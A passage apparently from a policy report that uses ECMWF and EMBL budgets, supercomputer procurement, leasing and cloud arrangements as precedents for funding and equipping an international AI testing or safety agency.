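The NIH is the most politically exposed of these sources. The United States is not a member of EMBL, so it has no duty to contribute and no notice period. To replace the NIH's €10.9 million, member states would have to raise their regular contributions by about 7%. That is affordable for the organisation as a whole. But a grant usually pays for a particular project or service, and the people working on it could lose their jobs long before the Council agreed on an increase.

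The special contributions include extra money from the British government for the second phase of a data infrastructure programme at EMBL-EBI. This is a third way to pay for computing and storage, between the common budget and a grant. One member pays more than its share for a facility on its own territory, and users everywhere benefit. The other members save money but depend on one government's decision to fund the next phase.

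In 2025, 32% of EMBL's spending went to research, 27% to scientific services (which include the databases), a third to support and administration, and 8% to training.

### Budget rules for a body that buys computing

Every winter ECMWF's Council adopts a budget for the following calendar year. A computer lease lasts much longer, so the budget sets two kinds of limit. A commitment limit caps what the Director-General may commit to for future years, and a payment limit caps what ECMWF may pay out in the budget year. For a four-year lease at £15 million a year, the Council would authorise a commitment of £60 million at the start and then a payment of £15 million in each annual budget. This gives the supplier a firm contract while leaving the members some control over each year's payments.

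Under EMBL's founding agreement, the *Accord instituant le Laboratoire européen de biologie moléculaire*, the Council also sets a spending ceiling for several years at a time. It then adopts annual budgets, each with an estimate for the following two years. An annual budget needs the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, and those in favour must also pay two-thirds of contributions, unless only one state votes against. This exception stops a single large contributor from blocking the budget alone.

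When its members have not agreed a budget, ECMWF may spend one twelfth of the previous budget each month. The limit applies separately to each budget line, and the money may go only to kinds of spending that the previous budget allowed. Suppose a new machine raises the yearly lease from £15 million to £30 million in a year when the members cannot agree a budget. ECMWF could pay only £1.25 million of the £2.5 million it owes the supplier each month. The Council can release several months' money at once, but this requires the same double majority as the budget, so it would not help in a real deadlock. If an AI agency's computing costs rise steeply from year to year, its rules should let it keep paying in full under contracts its Council has already approved.

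ECMWF's authority to sign new commitments lapses on 31 December if it has not been used. The President of the Council may let the centre carry some of it over for specific purchases, but only once and only up to 5% of the budget. The Director-General needs no approval to carry over money for contracts already signed, and ECMWF carried £14.3 million of commitments from 2024 into 2025. The deadline gives staff a strong reason to sign before the end of the year, which puts them in an awkward position when negotiating with suppliers. A 5% limit would be far too tight for an agency that spends most of its budget on chips and may wait months for them or for an export licence.

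Moving money between purposes is also slow by the standards of the AI industry. The Director-General may move up to £1 million from one chapter of the budget to another, within an overall limit of 5%. Larger transfers need approval from two-thirds of the Finance Committee. The four largest contributors always have seats on the committee, while the other 19 members share seats equal to a fifth of their number, in practice about four. The largest contributors therefore have much more influence over changes during the year than they have in the Council, where they hold four of the 23 votes.

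ECMWF's members can pay their contributions in two halves, before 20 January and before 1 June, or all at once before 20 March. If a state is late, ECMWF can charge interest at a bank's lending rate, and it may borrow to cover the gap. It earned £343,000 in interest on overdue contributions in 2024. At a rate of 7%, that would correspond to about £10 million arriving six months late. By the end of the year, states owed only £652,000, or 1% of that year's contributions. ECMWF's general reserve of £2.4 million would replace members' contributions for only about two weeks.

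ECMWF receives sterling from its states and euros from the EU, and it lost £1.1 million to exchange rate changes in 2024. An AI agency that collected euros and bought chips priced in dollars would face this currency risk on its largest purchase.

The rules on surpluses are the most useful ones for an AI agency. When ECMWF ends a year with money left over, its Council decides whether to keep it in reserve, spend it or credit it to the states. Each state has an account at the centre for these credits. The account earns interest and belongs to the state. These accounts held £7.1 million at the end of 2024.

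ECMWF had an unusually large surplus in 2022, at £16.3 million on a cash basis. According to its *Financial Statements of Account 2023*, the Council put £8.4 million of it into a four-year project to speed up machine learning, with part of the money set aside for joint work with member states. The centre could therefore start on a new technology within a year, without waiting for the next long-term programme or asking 23 finance ministries for more. The money was available partly by luck, but a treaty could plan for it by letting an AI agency keep a fixed share of its surpluses for unplanned research.

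### Room to grow or a second master

ECMWF's outside income may have let the centre grow beyond what its members were willing to pay for. It may also have made the centre answer to the European Commission as well as to its Council. The accounts support both interpretations, but they support the first more strongly.

Staff numbers rose by 45% between 2020 and 2024, while the states' contributions did not rise in real terms. In 2024 outside money covered £24.8 million of the £57.6 million in staff costs, or 43%. The two EU programmes also paid £5.9 million of the £24.1 million spent on computing. The budget rules make it easy to add staff with outside money, because the Council's binding limit on the number of posts applies to the centre's core activities. A member that opposes a bigger organisation therefore has less reason to object to posts that the EU pays for.

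Members bore some of the cost of this growth. ECMWF books all its pension costs under core activities, including those for people who work on EU programmes. In 2024, Copernicus and Destination Earth brought in £7.0 million more than the costs charged to them directly, mostly through a management fee for support. They accounted for 29% of staff costs, and the same share of the year's pension bill would be £4.4 million. Subtracting that leaves £2.6 million towards offices, administration and management for two programmes worth £70.7 million. The EU may be paying its full share of the overheads, but with little left over.

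The office in Bonn is the clearest sign that ECMWF answers to the EU as well as to its member states. ECMWF wrote in its 2020 accounts that its Council had approved the site "to comply with European Union funding policies". The centre thus opened a third site to keep receiving EU money. It planned for about 150 people there, but by 2025 the office had 38% of the centre's staff. The external auditors must also check the EU agreements separately, and the Director-General's yearly statement reports on the satisfaction of both the member states and the European Commission.

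The EU's timetable matters as much as its conditions. The Copernicus agreement runs until the end of 2028. Destination Earth is funded in short phases. BELSPO's *Destination Earth moves into Phase Three* (2026), a notice from the Belgian science policy office, reports that the Commission confirmed the third phase on 1 February 2026, to start that July and last 24 months. Staff on the project therefore had about five months' notice that it would continue, and both programmes now come up for renewal in 2028. If neither continued, the payments to contractors would end, but to keep its own staff on the two programmes, at £16.5 million a year, ECMWF would have to ask the states for 26% more.

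Even so, the members have kept control of what work the centre takes on. Under Article 2 of the *Amended Convention* (2005), work for third parties must fit the centre's purposes and have the Council's approval. Weather forecasting and climate monitoring use much the same models, data and skills, so the Commission has mostly bought more of what ECMWF already did. The Commission influenced where people work and which additional services exist, but the accounts contain no sign that it changed the forecasts.

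ECMWF's daily forecast does not get most of its funding from the EU. Core activities cost £81.0 million in 2024, of which states and customers paid £75.3 million. Surpluses could cover the £5.8 million gap for a while, but it would more than triple without sales income. Members would then have to pay more, cut the core service or rely more on fees from outside work, and the last option would give the Commission more influence than it has had so far.

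### Offers of money to an AI agency

An agency that accepted outside money on ECMWF's terms would need the same safeguard, a core service that its members can fund alone. Members would have to cover the staff and machines to test every model under the treaty if it were a testing agency, or the inspectors if it were a verification agency. Outside money could then pay for additional research, training or computing, and losing it would set the agency back but not stop the work that states rely on.

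The most likely donor is a state that wants to host the agency, as the United Kingdom wanted to host EMBL's data services. Such an offer is fairly safe if it pays for something that lasts, such as a building, a power connection or a machine with its running costs covered to the end of its life. It is riskier if it pays salaries year by year. The treaty should exclude voluntary payments from the calculation of any votes weighted by contributions, since otherwise a rich member could buy a veto.

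How much an agency can rely on one country's money also depends on its task. Other countries can use a laboratory funded largely by the United States without much worry, but they would have good reason to doubt an inspectorate funded the same way, especially when it cleared an American company. ECMWF's optional programmes brought in only £0.5 million in extra money from willing members in 2024, so a similar provision probably would not pay for a large cluster.

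EU money comes in large amounts, under written agreements and often in advance. At the end of 2024 ECMWF held £38.6 million in cash that the Commission had paid before the work was done. The money also comes with conditions on location and eligibility, and the EU's budget cycle sets the renewal date. These terms are reasonable if the agency's members are mostly European. But if they include the United States, China or India, an agency with two-fifths of its income from the EU would look like an EU programme that other countries had joined. The agency could limit the problem by accepting EU money only for separate services, with separate accounts and staff contracts that end with the funding. Choosing a site that meets the EU's conditions from the start would also help, since ECMWF had to add one after 45 years.

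Neither ECMWF nor EMBL offers a close precedent for accepting a gift from AI companies, because neither regulates its donors. A developer would benefit from lenient testing of its own model, whereas a company buying a weather forecast has no such conflict of interest. Even if the gift had no effect on the test results, other companies and governments could not be sure of that.

ECMWF's rules on gifts would be too weak for an AI agency. The Director-General needs the Council's authorisation to accept money or any gift that might create an obligation later, but may go ahead if the Council has not objected within two months. The Director-General can accept any other gift alone, which could include a cloud company's offer of free computing time with no formal conditions. Such an offer might be worth more than a year of member contributions. The agency would then build its tests around one supplier's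 machines and find it expensive to switch. An AI treaty should require a vote to approve any gift from a company that the agency tests or buys from, whether it comes as money, chips, computing time or staff on loan.

A compulsory fee is much less of a problem than a gift, because no company could threaten to withdraw it. Every developer above a certain size would pay for testing, whatever the result, at a rate set by the Council. The fee would work like ECMWF's rule that third parties pay the cost of the work they request, except that developers could not choose whether to be tested or who tested them. Income would still fall if companies merged or trained fewer large models, so the fee should cover the variable cost of each test, and member states should pay for the permanent staff and machines. Access to the models should be a separate legal duty, because a company that provides both money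 and access as a favour can withdraw both at once.

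## Buying a supercomputer, from first enquiry to working service

ECMWF replaces its supercomputer every four or five years, and arranging a replacement takes almost as long. The Council approved the business case for the current Atos machine in December 2017. The machine began producing the forecasts in October 2022 and should run until October 2027. An AI agency that followed the same procedure would still be using its chips six to nine years after choosing them.

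### From enquiry to acceptance

ECMWF began the search for its next machine with a request for information, a questionnaire that buyers use to learn what the market can offer before they decide what to ask for. In March 2024 it sent suppliers 43 questions and gave them eight weeks to answer (ECMWF, 2024). It asked which processors and storage would be on sale in 2026 and 2027, how much electricity they would use, roughly what they would cost and what might delay them. It also asked for the price of "building blocks", such as one rack of nodes (the separate computers that make up a cluster), so it could estimate the cost of machines of different sizes. The answers did not commit either side to a deal.

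The centre's staff then work out several options, the member states' technical committees review them, and the Council decides how much to spend before it sees any bids. Hawkins and Weger report in *HPC2020* that the Council raised the supercomputing budget by about 75% for the Atos machine. The new budget had to cover four years of the service contract and part of the electricity.

ECMWF then issues an invitation to tender. Suppliers had about four months to bid in each of the last two procurements. ECMWF judged the 2019 bids on committed performance, the installation plan, flexibility and risk, technical quality, environmental impact, support and price. A group of member-state experts reviewed the choice, and in December 2019, nine months after bidding closed, the Council authorised the Director-General to sign the contract. The Council meets twice a year, so missing one session can delay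 a proposal by six months.

| Step | Atos machine | Its replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | – | March to May 2024 |
| Council decides on funding | December 2017 | Planned for December 2024, still open in mid-2025 |
| Invitation to tender | November 2018 | 17 October 2025 |
| Bids due | March 2019 | 18 February 2026 |
| Contract | December 2019 | Planned start 17 December 2026 |
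| Installation | Planned for 2020 | Planned in phases during 2027 |
| Forecasts move to the machine | Planned for September 2021, happened on 18 October 2022 | Planned by the end of October 2027 |
| End of service | 31 October 2027, with an option to extend | 31 October 2032, with options to extend |

Once the supplier has built the machine, it has to pass a series of acceptance tests. Hawkins and Weger describe five for the Atos machine:

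- In the factory, ECMWF runs a large part of the system for five days. The supplier has plenty of engineers there to fix what goes wrong.
- On site, ECMWF repeats the checks to make sure that the machine survived the journey and that the supplier has corrected the faults.
- In the user acceptance test, the first users log in while the supplier builds up from one cluster to four. The system must already be available for an agreed share of the time.
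- In the operational test, the whole machine must reach the promised speed and then run reliably for 30 days. ECMWF runs its real forecasts on it to see whether they finish on time.
- In the final reliability test, outside users receive trial data and prepare their own systems for the change.

During the later tests the old and new machines run side by side, so that staff can compare their results and forecasts can continue if the new machine fails. The overlap lasts for months and needs floor space, cooling and electricity for both. The Bologna site has 10 megawatts of power, and ECMWF staff warned in October 2024 that this limit might restrict the next overlap. An AI agency with a much larger cluster would have the same problem on a bigger scale. It would have to either leave much of its power connection unused between replacements or switch off old chips before it had finished testing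 the new ones.

### Why ECMWF buys performance and not parts

A benchmark is a set of programs that all bidders run on their own hardware so the buyer can compare the results. ECMWF's benchmarks use its own forecasting software, and it wrote two for the Atos tender. The capability benchmark imitated the daily forecast at the finer grids ECMWF hoped to use later, and measured how quickly a machine could finish urgent work. The capacity benchmark imitated ordinary research and measured how much work a machine could get through. Both included writing large files to disk and reading them back, because slow storage can leave a fast processor idle.

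People usually describe a supercomputer by its peak speed, the number of operations a second it could do if every processor were busy all the time. Real programs run well below that speed. Suppose one supplier offers a 100-petaflop machine that runs the forecasting model at 5% of its peak, and another offers a 60-petaflop machine that runs it at 10%. The smaller machine would run the model faster, at 6 petaflops compared with 5. The peak figure can also vary with how it is calculated. ECMWF's staff put the peak of the Atos machine at over 40 petaflops, while the centre's annual report gives 30.

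A list of parts would also have been a misleading guide to performance. The Atos machine has only 7% more compute nodes than the Cray it replaced, but four times as many processor cores, and Atos promised about five times the Cray's performance on the benchmarks. Because ECMWF's contract is for that result, a supplier that has overestimated its chips must make up the shortfall. This matters because bidders are partly guessing. In the 2024 questionnaire, for example, ECMWF asked them for measured times on current hardware and predicted times for the chips of 2026 and 2027.

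ECMWF also fixed the budget and asked for as much performance as the money would buy. The members therefore knew the cost early, and the competition determined the size of the machine. They paid about 75% more than before for five times the performance, so each pound bought almost three times as much computing.

The 2024 benchmarks were broader. Suppliers had to run the physics-based model on a single node at grid spacings of about 64, 32 and 18 kilometres, at least three times each, and measure the electricity used. They also had to train AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, for three rounds of 1,000 steps, first on one accelerator (a chip, such as a GPU, that does many simple calculations at once) and then on several. ECMWF also invited them to work out how many nodes it would take to finish a 15-day forecast on a 9-kilometre grid in under an hour, and then on a 4-kilometre grid.

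An AI agency could buy the same way, but its benchmark would depend on its task. A testing agency might ask how many complete sets of tests a machine can run in a week on a model of a given size. A safety laboratory would care more about how many medium-sized experiments can run at once, and an agency that trains models would care more about how long one very large run takes.

These tasks also call for different designs. ECMWF's machine has over a million processor cores, but jobs that need fewer than 8,000 account for 90% of its computing. ECMWF could therefore split the machine into four separate clusters, so that it can repair or upgrade one while the forecasts run on the others. Such a split would hinder a frontier training run, which needs thousands of accelerators working as one system.

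ECMWF gives bidders its own software under licence and asks them to return any changes they make to it. An AI agency could not give bidders a company's model weights or a confidential test for bioweapons knowledge. It would have to write a public substitute that puts the same load on the hardware, and check that the substitute stays realistic as models change.

### Why the Atos machine was late

The four-year service contract with Atos was worth over €80 million. Atos was to install the machine in the new data centre in Bologna. The machine was due to replace two Cray clusters in Reading in September 2021. All operational forecasts have come from Bologna since 18 October 2022, more than 13 months later than planned. ECMWF shut down the Cray system about two weeks after that.

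The lease began even later. According to ECMWF's accounts for 2024, it was due to start on 1 September 2021, after acceptance testing, but started on 1 April 2023. For five and a half months, the centre issued its forecasts from a machine whose lease had not begun, probably because Atos had not yet passed the last tests. ECMWF had originally planned to send users only trial data until the final test was over. But by October 2022 the Cray clusters were more than a year past their planned retirement, and waiting for full acceptance would have meant keeping them for another winter.

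The building was probably the main cause of the delay. Italy handed it over only in 2022, so a full service in September 2021 was hardly possible with any supplier. The pandemic may also have contributed, as Hawkins and Weger warned in 2020 that it might change the timetable. The move was also unusually large, because ECMWF was transferring hundreds of petabytes of archived data along with its software.

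Atos was responsible for at least part of the trouble, since it had to pay liquidated damages. These are sums a contract fixes in advance for a particular failure, often per week of delay, so that the customer need not prove its loss in court. At the end of 2023 Atos owed ECMWF £3 million. A year later, all the miscellaneous debts owed to the centre totalled only £2.2 million, so Atos must have paid at least part of the sum. ECMWF's accounts do not specify the breach, but the part of the delay hardest to blame on the building is the five and a half months after the forecasts moved.

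The damages were equal to about ten weeks of payments for the machine and did not make up for what the members lost. ECMWF had bought the machine mainly to run its ensemble forecasts on a 9-kilometre grid instead of an 18-kilometre one. It planned to do so shortly after the machine entered service in 2021, but did not make the change until June 2023, three and a half years after signing the contract and more than four years after suppliers submitted their bids.

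Two precautions limited the harm. From March 2020 ECMWF had a 60-node test system in Reading, so staff could start adapting their software long before the building was ready. Atos later planned to reuse the test system's parts in Bologna. ECMWF was also able to keep the old machine running. An AI agency's first contract should set the price of keeping its machine running past the planned end date, because a supplier that knows its customer cannot leave can charge more. The agency should also settle who pays if the host country delivers the building late. Otherwise the supplier can argue that its machine would have been ready on time.

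### What the machine costs each year

ECMWF pays two companies for its supercomputer. The French bank Société Générale leases it the hardware, and Atos maintains the machine under a service contract. The lease is an operating lease, so the bank keeps a significant part of the risks and rewards of ownership. If the machine is worth less than expected when the lease ends, the bank bears most of the loss.

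| Yearly cost | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lease from Société Générale | 11.3 | 52% |
| Atos service contract | 3.9 | 18% |
| Electricity (estimate) | 6.3 | 29% |
| Total | 21.5 | 100% |

The first two figures are the payments due in 2025, as recorded in the accounts at the end of 2024. The electricity figure is 95% of the 2024 bill for water, gas and electricity, because ECMWF told suppliers that the supercomputer and its cooling use about that share of its energy. The actual cost may be a little lower, since the bill includes water. At 2023 prices electricity would have cost about £8.5 million, adding a tenth to the cost of the machine.

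The total is about an eighth of the £170 million that the centre spent in 2024, including internal tax. It excludes the data archive, the staff who look after the systems, and the building, which Italy provides free. The service contract covers support at all hours and a full-time analyst who helps users adapt their programs. ECMWF aims to keep 99% of the main compute nodes in each cluster available. For the next machine, it has asked for engineers who know the system and can start work within an hour of a call, because the forecasts finish at most about 30 minutes before they are due.

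Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the yearly lease and service payments both fell by 4.5% in pounds, most likely because ECMWF owes them in euros and the pound had risen. At the exchange rates of the time, the payments come to about €18 million a year, or €73 million over four years. Some of the remaining contract value may have gone on installation and early use. ECMWF spent £19.1 million on hiring and leasing in 2023 and £14.9 million in 2024, even though the new lease covered just nine months of 2023. It may therefore have paid for the machine before the lease formally began.

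### The replacement

In March 2024, ECMWF planned for its Council to decide on the next purchase that December. In mid-2025, however, Florence Rabier, then Director-General, still counted "securing the funding decision" among the tasks for her last six months (ECMWF, 2025). The centre nevertheless issued the tender on 17 October 2025, within the period it had planned. ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility* (2025) set a bid deadline of 18 February 2026 and a contract term from 17 December 2026 to 31 October 2032. The service is to last five years, one more than the initial term of the Atos contract.

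ECMWF's advance notice, *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)*, divides the purchase into two parts. The first is a highly reliable system for the daily physics-based and AI-based forecasts. The supplier must install it in Bologna as several clusters, in phases during 2027. *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Snell, 2026) explains that ECMWF insists on its own site for this part because forecasts cannot wait for shared capacity to become free.

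The second part is hardware for training machine-learning models. Suppliers may put it in Bologna, in a remote data centre or in a public cloud. Its location matters less because training can stop and restart without delaying a forecast. The contract must also cover software licences, upgrades, maintenance, training and help with the move, and include options to extend the service and add capacity on site or elsewhere.

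This division would suit an AI agency well. An agency could keep control of the machines for its treaty duties, such as required tests or work with secret weights, and let suppliers compete to provide the rest wherever it is cheapest. But two systems in different places need two sets of security checks and a fast connection between them. ECMWF told suppliers that a fully remote system would have to read four petabytes a day from its archive and write another four back.

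ECMWF had hoped to submit the contract to its Council in mid-2026. The Council met on 16 June and discussed the computing the centre will need and the risks to Europe of having too little, according to ECMWF (2026), but the centre announced no contract. The same month, the new Director-General, Florian Pappenberger, appealed to governments in ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts*, arguing that maintaining a capability is far more effective than rebuilding it later.

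ECMWF did not name a winner or a price in its statements that summer. The planned start of 17 December 2026 suggests that it meant to seek approval at the Council's winter session. An appeal for money four months after bids were due suggests that the centre could not buy as much as it wanted within its budget. The bids may have been expensive, or the members may have been slow to commit the full sum. For comparison, five years at the Atos contract's €20 million a year would cost €100 million, before any increase for machine learning.

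The centre has some time to spare, although its documents give different end dates for the Atos contract. The date is 30 September 2026 in the 2024 accounts, but the end of October 2027 in both the request for information and the tender. The earlier date is probably the end of the term ECMWF had already committed to pay for, since the lease payments in the accounts stop on that date. The later date would then include a 13-month extension, costing about £16 million at the current rate, which the accounts do not list among the centre's commitments. ECMWF can also extend the contract by the month or quarter after October 2027 if the new machine is late.

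### A slow cycle and fast chips

Suppliers bid for the present machine in March 2019, and it is due to run until October 2027, more than eight and a half years later. For the replacement, the gap between the bids and the end of service will be six years and eight months. Such long gaps are manageable in weather forecasting because physics-based models change gradually and still run on an older computer. But even at ECMWF, the original specification was soon out of date.

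In 2019 GPUs were only a possible later addition to the Atos contract. By October 2024 the centre was training AIFS on 32 nodes with four GPUs each, and the Council had approved money for more. A year later, machine learning was one of the two purposes of the tender. ECMWF could adapt because it had negotiated options for extra hardware at the start. Hardware added this way may cost more, because chipmakers may offer their best discounts only on the first large order. In 2024 ECMWF therefore asked suppliers how they could show that later additions were good value without a new competition.

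A long buying cycle is a greater disadvantage for AI computing than for traditional scientific computing, because AI hardware is improving faster. According to IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026), the European supercomputer LUMI-AI will have about ten times the AI performance of the existing LUMI, but not quite twice its performance in traditional scientific computing. If the AI performance that a euro buys doubled every two years, chips chosen in February 2026 would offer about a tenth as much performance per euro as new ones by the time ECMWF's next contract ends. An agency on the same schedule would still have working machines, but a company that spent the same amount in 2032 would have about ten times as much computing.

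An AI agency could most easily speed up buying a supercomputer in the two years before signing the contract. For the Atos machine, ECMWF took 11 months to go from the funding decision to the tender, four to collect bids, and nine to choose a supplier and get approval. An agency's Council could set a spending limit for several years and let the director sign any contract within it. The agency could also agree terms with several suppliers in advance and ask them for new quotations whenever it needed chips. Members would no longer vote on each machine, a right ECMWF's large contributors would be unlikely to give up, but they would still control total spending.

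The agency could also buy a quarter of its chips each year and keep each batch for four years. Over time, the average age of its chips would be the same as with one big order every four years, but some would always be nearly new. This would suit testing and safety research, which consist of many separate jobs. It would be a poor choice for training a frontier model, because a single run works best on many identical chips.

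### Lease or purchase

ECMWF prefers to get its supercomputer as a service, but in 2024 it also invited suppliers to propose a purchase with a buy-back at the end, and asked them how to reduce financing costs. Suppose a machine costs €50 million and a bank charges 5% interest. Four equal annual payments, made at the end of each year, would be €14.1 million each, or €56.4 million in total. If the bank expected to sell the used machine for €5 million, it could reduce the total to about €51.8 million. A buyer who paid cash and later sold the machine for €5 million would spend €45 million, nearly €7 million less.

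ECMWF does not have the cash to buy a supercomputer outright. Four years of lease payments come to about £45 million, which is 72% of what its member states contributed in 2024 and many times its general reserve. To buy the machine, it would have to ask members for a much larger payment in one year than in the next three. Equal lease payments fit the way governments set budgets. Under the lease, the bank also bears the risk that the hardware loses value, and the supplier takes the old equipment away.

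A new AI agency might find it harder to get a lease. ECMWF had been collecting contributions from its members for more than 40 years when it signed its lease with Société Générale. A bank would want to know who would pay if two members left a new agency in its second year, and would probably ask for a guarantee from the member states. The cost of that guarantee could cancel much of the advantage of leasing.

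Security is a stronger argument for buying. At the end of a lease the hardware goes back to its owner, so an agency that has kept model weights on it would need the right to remove and destroy the storage. Ownership would also let the agency keep old chips for less urgent work. Leasing makes more sense for an agency that tests models through companies' interfaces, because it holds few secrets and cannot easily predict how much computing it will need. The founders should buy at least the machines that store model weights if they start with a large one-off gift from a host or if the weights will be dangerous.

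### Changing suppliers

ECMWF has often changed suppliers, which suggests that its competitions are real:

| Supplier | In use | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Cray and Fujitsu | Before 2002 | – |
| IBM | 2002–2014 | Long enough for two or three contracts of the usual length |
| Cray, later part of HPE | 2014–2022 | Two clusters with 260,000 cores at the end |
| Atos | Since 2022 | Four clusters with just over a million cores |

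With each change, staff must adapt and test their programs on the new machine. ECMWF reduces this work by writing software that does not depend on one manufacturer. It is preparing its physics-based model for GPUs with tools that translate the code automatically, and AIFS uses PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework that can in principle run on several kinds of accelerator.

The supplier may also change its name or owner during a contract. The company that made ECMWF's machine traded as Atos in 2019 and as Eviden in 2024, and it now belongs to the French state under its older name, Bull, as Kelly reported in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (2026). Government ownership may make Bull a safer partner for a five-year contract. But if Bull bids for ECMWF's next machine, France will own a bidder and, as one of the largest contributors, vote on the result.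 An AI agency with the United States as a member would have a similar conflict whenever it bought American chips. Its treaty could bar members from voting on contracts with companies their governments own, but extending the ban to every company based in a member state might leave too few countries to decide.

An AI agency would also have less bargaining power than ECMWF. Several companies can assemble a supercomputer, but they depend on the same few manufacturers for accelerators. ECMWF can persuade suppliers to answer 43 questions, run its benchmarks at their own expense and wait most of a year for a decision, partly because a leading weather centre is a prestigious customer. A chipmaker with more orders from AI companies than it can fill has little reason to do the same for a new agency. The founders may have to pay in advance to reserve production, or ask member governments to secure a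 share of the supply before the agency issues its first tender.

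## Owning, renting or borrowing computing capacity, and sharing it

ECMWF runs its daily forecasts on a dedicated supercomputer at its own site in Bologna. It borrows time on five other European supercomputers for the EU's Destination Earth project, and it runs half of a shared cloud for national weather services. Each choice depended mostly on whether the work could wait. An AI agency would also have to consider who else could see its work.

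### Four ways to get computing

| Source of computing | What it guarantees | Who can cut it off | Who can see the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machine on the agency's site | Capacity at any hour, with the agency deciding what runs first | The host country, or a supplier that stops maintenance | The agency's staff and the supplier's engineers |
| Commercial cloud | Whatever the contract promises, with a higher price for reserved capacity | The provider, or the government of the provider's country | The provider sees how much the agency uses and when, and may be able to see data during processing |
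| Time on machines owned by others | A share of the time over some months, but usually not at a particular hour | The owner, when the grant ends or the machine fails | The owner's system administrators |
| Access supplied by organisations the agency works with | Only what the agreement allows | The organisation that supplies it | That organisation, down to each query if it keeps logs |

Encryption protects data stored in a cloud, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to compute with it. Some chips can hide the data from the cloud provider during computation, but the agency then has to trust the chipmaker instead.

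A cloud customer can usually claim compensation for an outage, but a scientist with a free grant of supercomputer time usually cannot. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026) describes how such an outage affected an experiment at LCLS, an X-ray laser in California. LCLS sends its measurements to a supercomputing centre at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which analyses them while the experiment runs. In 2025 a power cut stopped most of the centre's machines, and the experiment was "flying blind" for about an hour, or roughly three samples. The software could also run at other centres, which probably kept the interruption short.

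ECMWF's Bologna site has more protection against such a failure. According to ECMWF, the site has enough diesel to run at full power for 72 hours.

### Why ECMWF wants its own machine

According to Snell, ECMWF staff gave two main reasons in September 2026 for keeping a dedicated machine. The first is that forecasts have to run on schedule several times a day, with enough spare capacity for technical faults and urgent reruns. Michael Hawkins, who heads the centre's supercomputing and cloud systems, said that computing for such a service "cannot be treated as a best-effort resource". The second is that a dedicated machine keeps an important capability "under trusted European governance".

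These reasons count against different alternatives. European governance is an argument against using an American cloud company, but EuroHPC's machines are also under European control. ECMWF's schedule is an argument against EuroHPC's usual terms, but a cloud company could in principle reserve enough machines at a high enough price. ECMWF therefore needs both reasons to justify having its own site. The governance argument is also weaker than it sounds, because the machine in Bologna uses processors from AMD and Nvidia, two American companies.

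ECMWF also had an interest in making this case, because it had asked governments for money that summer, arguing that investment would reduce "dependence on external infrastructures". Still, its use of the present machine supports the argument about the schedule. About a quarter of the capacity goes to its own time-critical work, a quarter to member states, and the rest to its research department. The forecasts need more capacity at some times of day than at others, and even at the peak they should fit on two of the four clusters. Research jobs run on the same clusters and use the capacity that the forecasts leave free.

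ECMWF's research computing capacity also serves as a backup for its forecasts. If a cluster fails, ECMWF can delay research and run the forecast on another cluster. It also keeps matching copies of the storage for urgent work in each of its two computer halls. If it rented a quarter of someone else's machine, it could not tell the other users to stop. An AI agency that did both testing and safety research could use the same arrangement. Tests would take priority when a company was about to release a model, and researchers would use the machine the rest of the time.

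### Destination Earth on borrowed machines

Destination Earth needs more computing than ECMWF has to spare. Its simulations cover the globe at a grid spacing of 5 kilometres and some regions at 500 metres, and they produce up to one simulated year per day. ECMWF's *Harnessing EuroHPC to build digital twins of the Earth* (2026) lists five EuroHPC machines that run these simulations: LUMI in Finland, MareNostrum 5 in Spain, Leonardo in Italy, MeluXina in Luxembourg and JUPITER in Germany. ECMWF also uses the machines to train AI models of the ocean, sea ice and land.

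Wood reports in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* that the project used 6.5 million node-hours on ordinary processors and 4.2 million on GPUs in 2023–2025. A node-hour is one node running for an hour. ECMWF had 32 GPU nodes in October 2024. Running nonstop for three years, they would have supplied about 840,000 node-hours, a fifth of the GPU time the project borrowed.

Most scientists apply for EuroHPC time through open calls. For the largest projects there are two deadlines a year, each followed by a six-month review, so an applicant who has just missed a deadline may wait a year. Destination Earth gets its time free and without a call, because EU law recognises it as a strategic initiative. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) describes a request that the project sent on 1 October 2024. EuroHPC's executive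 director assessed its relevance, the European Commission confirmed that it was eligible, and the director then made a technical assessment. The Governing Board approved the request on 27 November, eight weeks after it arrived.

The project's approved share is 5% of EuroHPC's time on each machine, but EuroHPC controls only part of the machine's total time. PRACE, an older European supercomputing partnership, puts the EU's share of the earlier machines at 35% to 50%, so the project is sure of only about 2% of a whole machine. It may use twice as much until another strategic initiative needs the time, but EuroHPC can reduce the project's share on any machine where the project fails to use its time.

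The commitment ends at the end of 2026, about 18 months before the current phase of Destination Earth, so the project needs a further decision. Other users may compete for the same computing time. Filipcic's *Summary of the EU Meeting* describes discussions about allocations, logins and storage between the four large experiments at CERN's collider and several of the centres that run EuroHPC machines.

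ECMWF wrote its forecasting system for a dedicated machine, and moving it to other machines took a lot of work. Early slides published by the ICES Foundation (2022) warned that LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 would each need different changes to the software, and described a complicated arrangement between the Commission, EuroHPC, the computing centres and the three organisations that run the project. Later slides from ECMWF list "operational challenges" with the speed of climate simulations on LUMI and MareNostrum 5, and with uneven performance on Leonardo. The team responded with automated tests and regular measurements of the software's performance.

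Uneven performance is tolerable in a climate simulation that takes weeks, since the result is still useful if it arrives a day late. ECMWF could not run its daily forecast with such uneven performance. Thanks to the work on portability, Anemoi, the framework that ECMWF and national weather services built for AI models, now runs on several EuroHPC systems, so losing one machine would be less serious.

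An AI agency could ask for similar terms. A grant of free computing time under a standing agreement would suit safety research on models whose weights are already public. But EuroHPC ordinarily gives access only to users in the EU and in countries associated with certain EU programmes, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. An agency with members outside those countries would need a special agreement, or similar offers from other countries.

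### The European Weather Cloud

ECMWF and EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite organisation, jointly run the European Weather Cloud for work that does not suit a supercomputer. They began a pilot in 2019 and declared the cloud operational in September 2023 (Abellan, Baousis and colleagues, 2024, *The European Weather Cloud is now operational*). Users can set up their own virtual machines close to the data and publish their results on the Internet. ECMWF manages the software on its supercomputer, which is not meant for hosting public websites.

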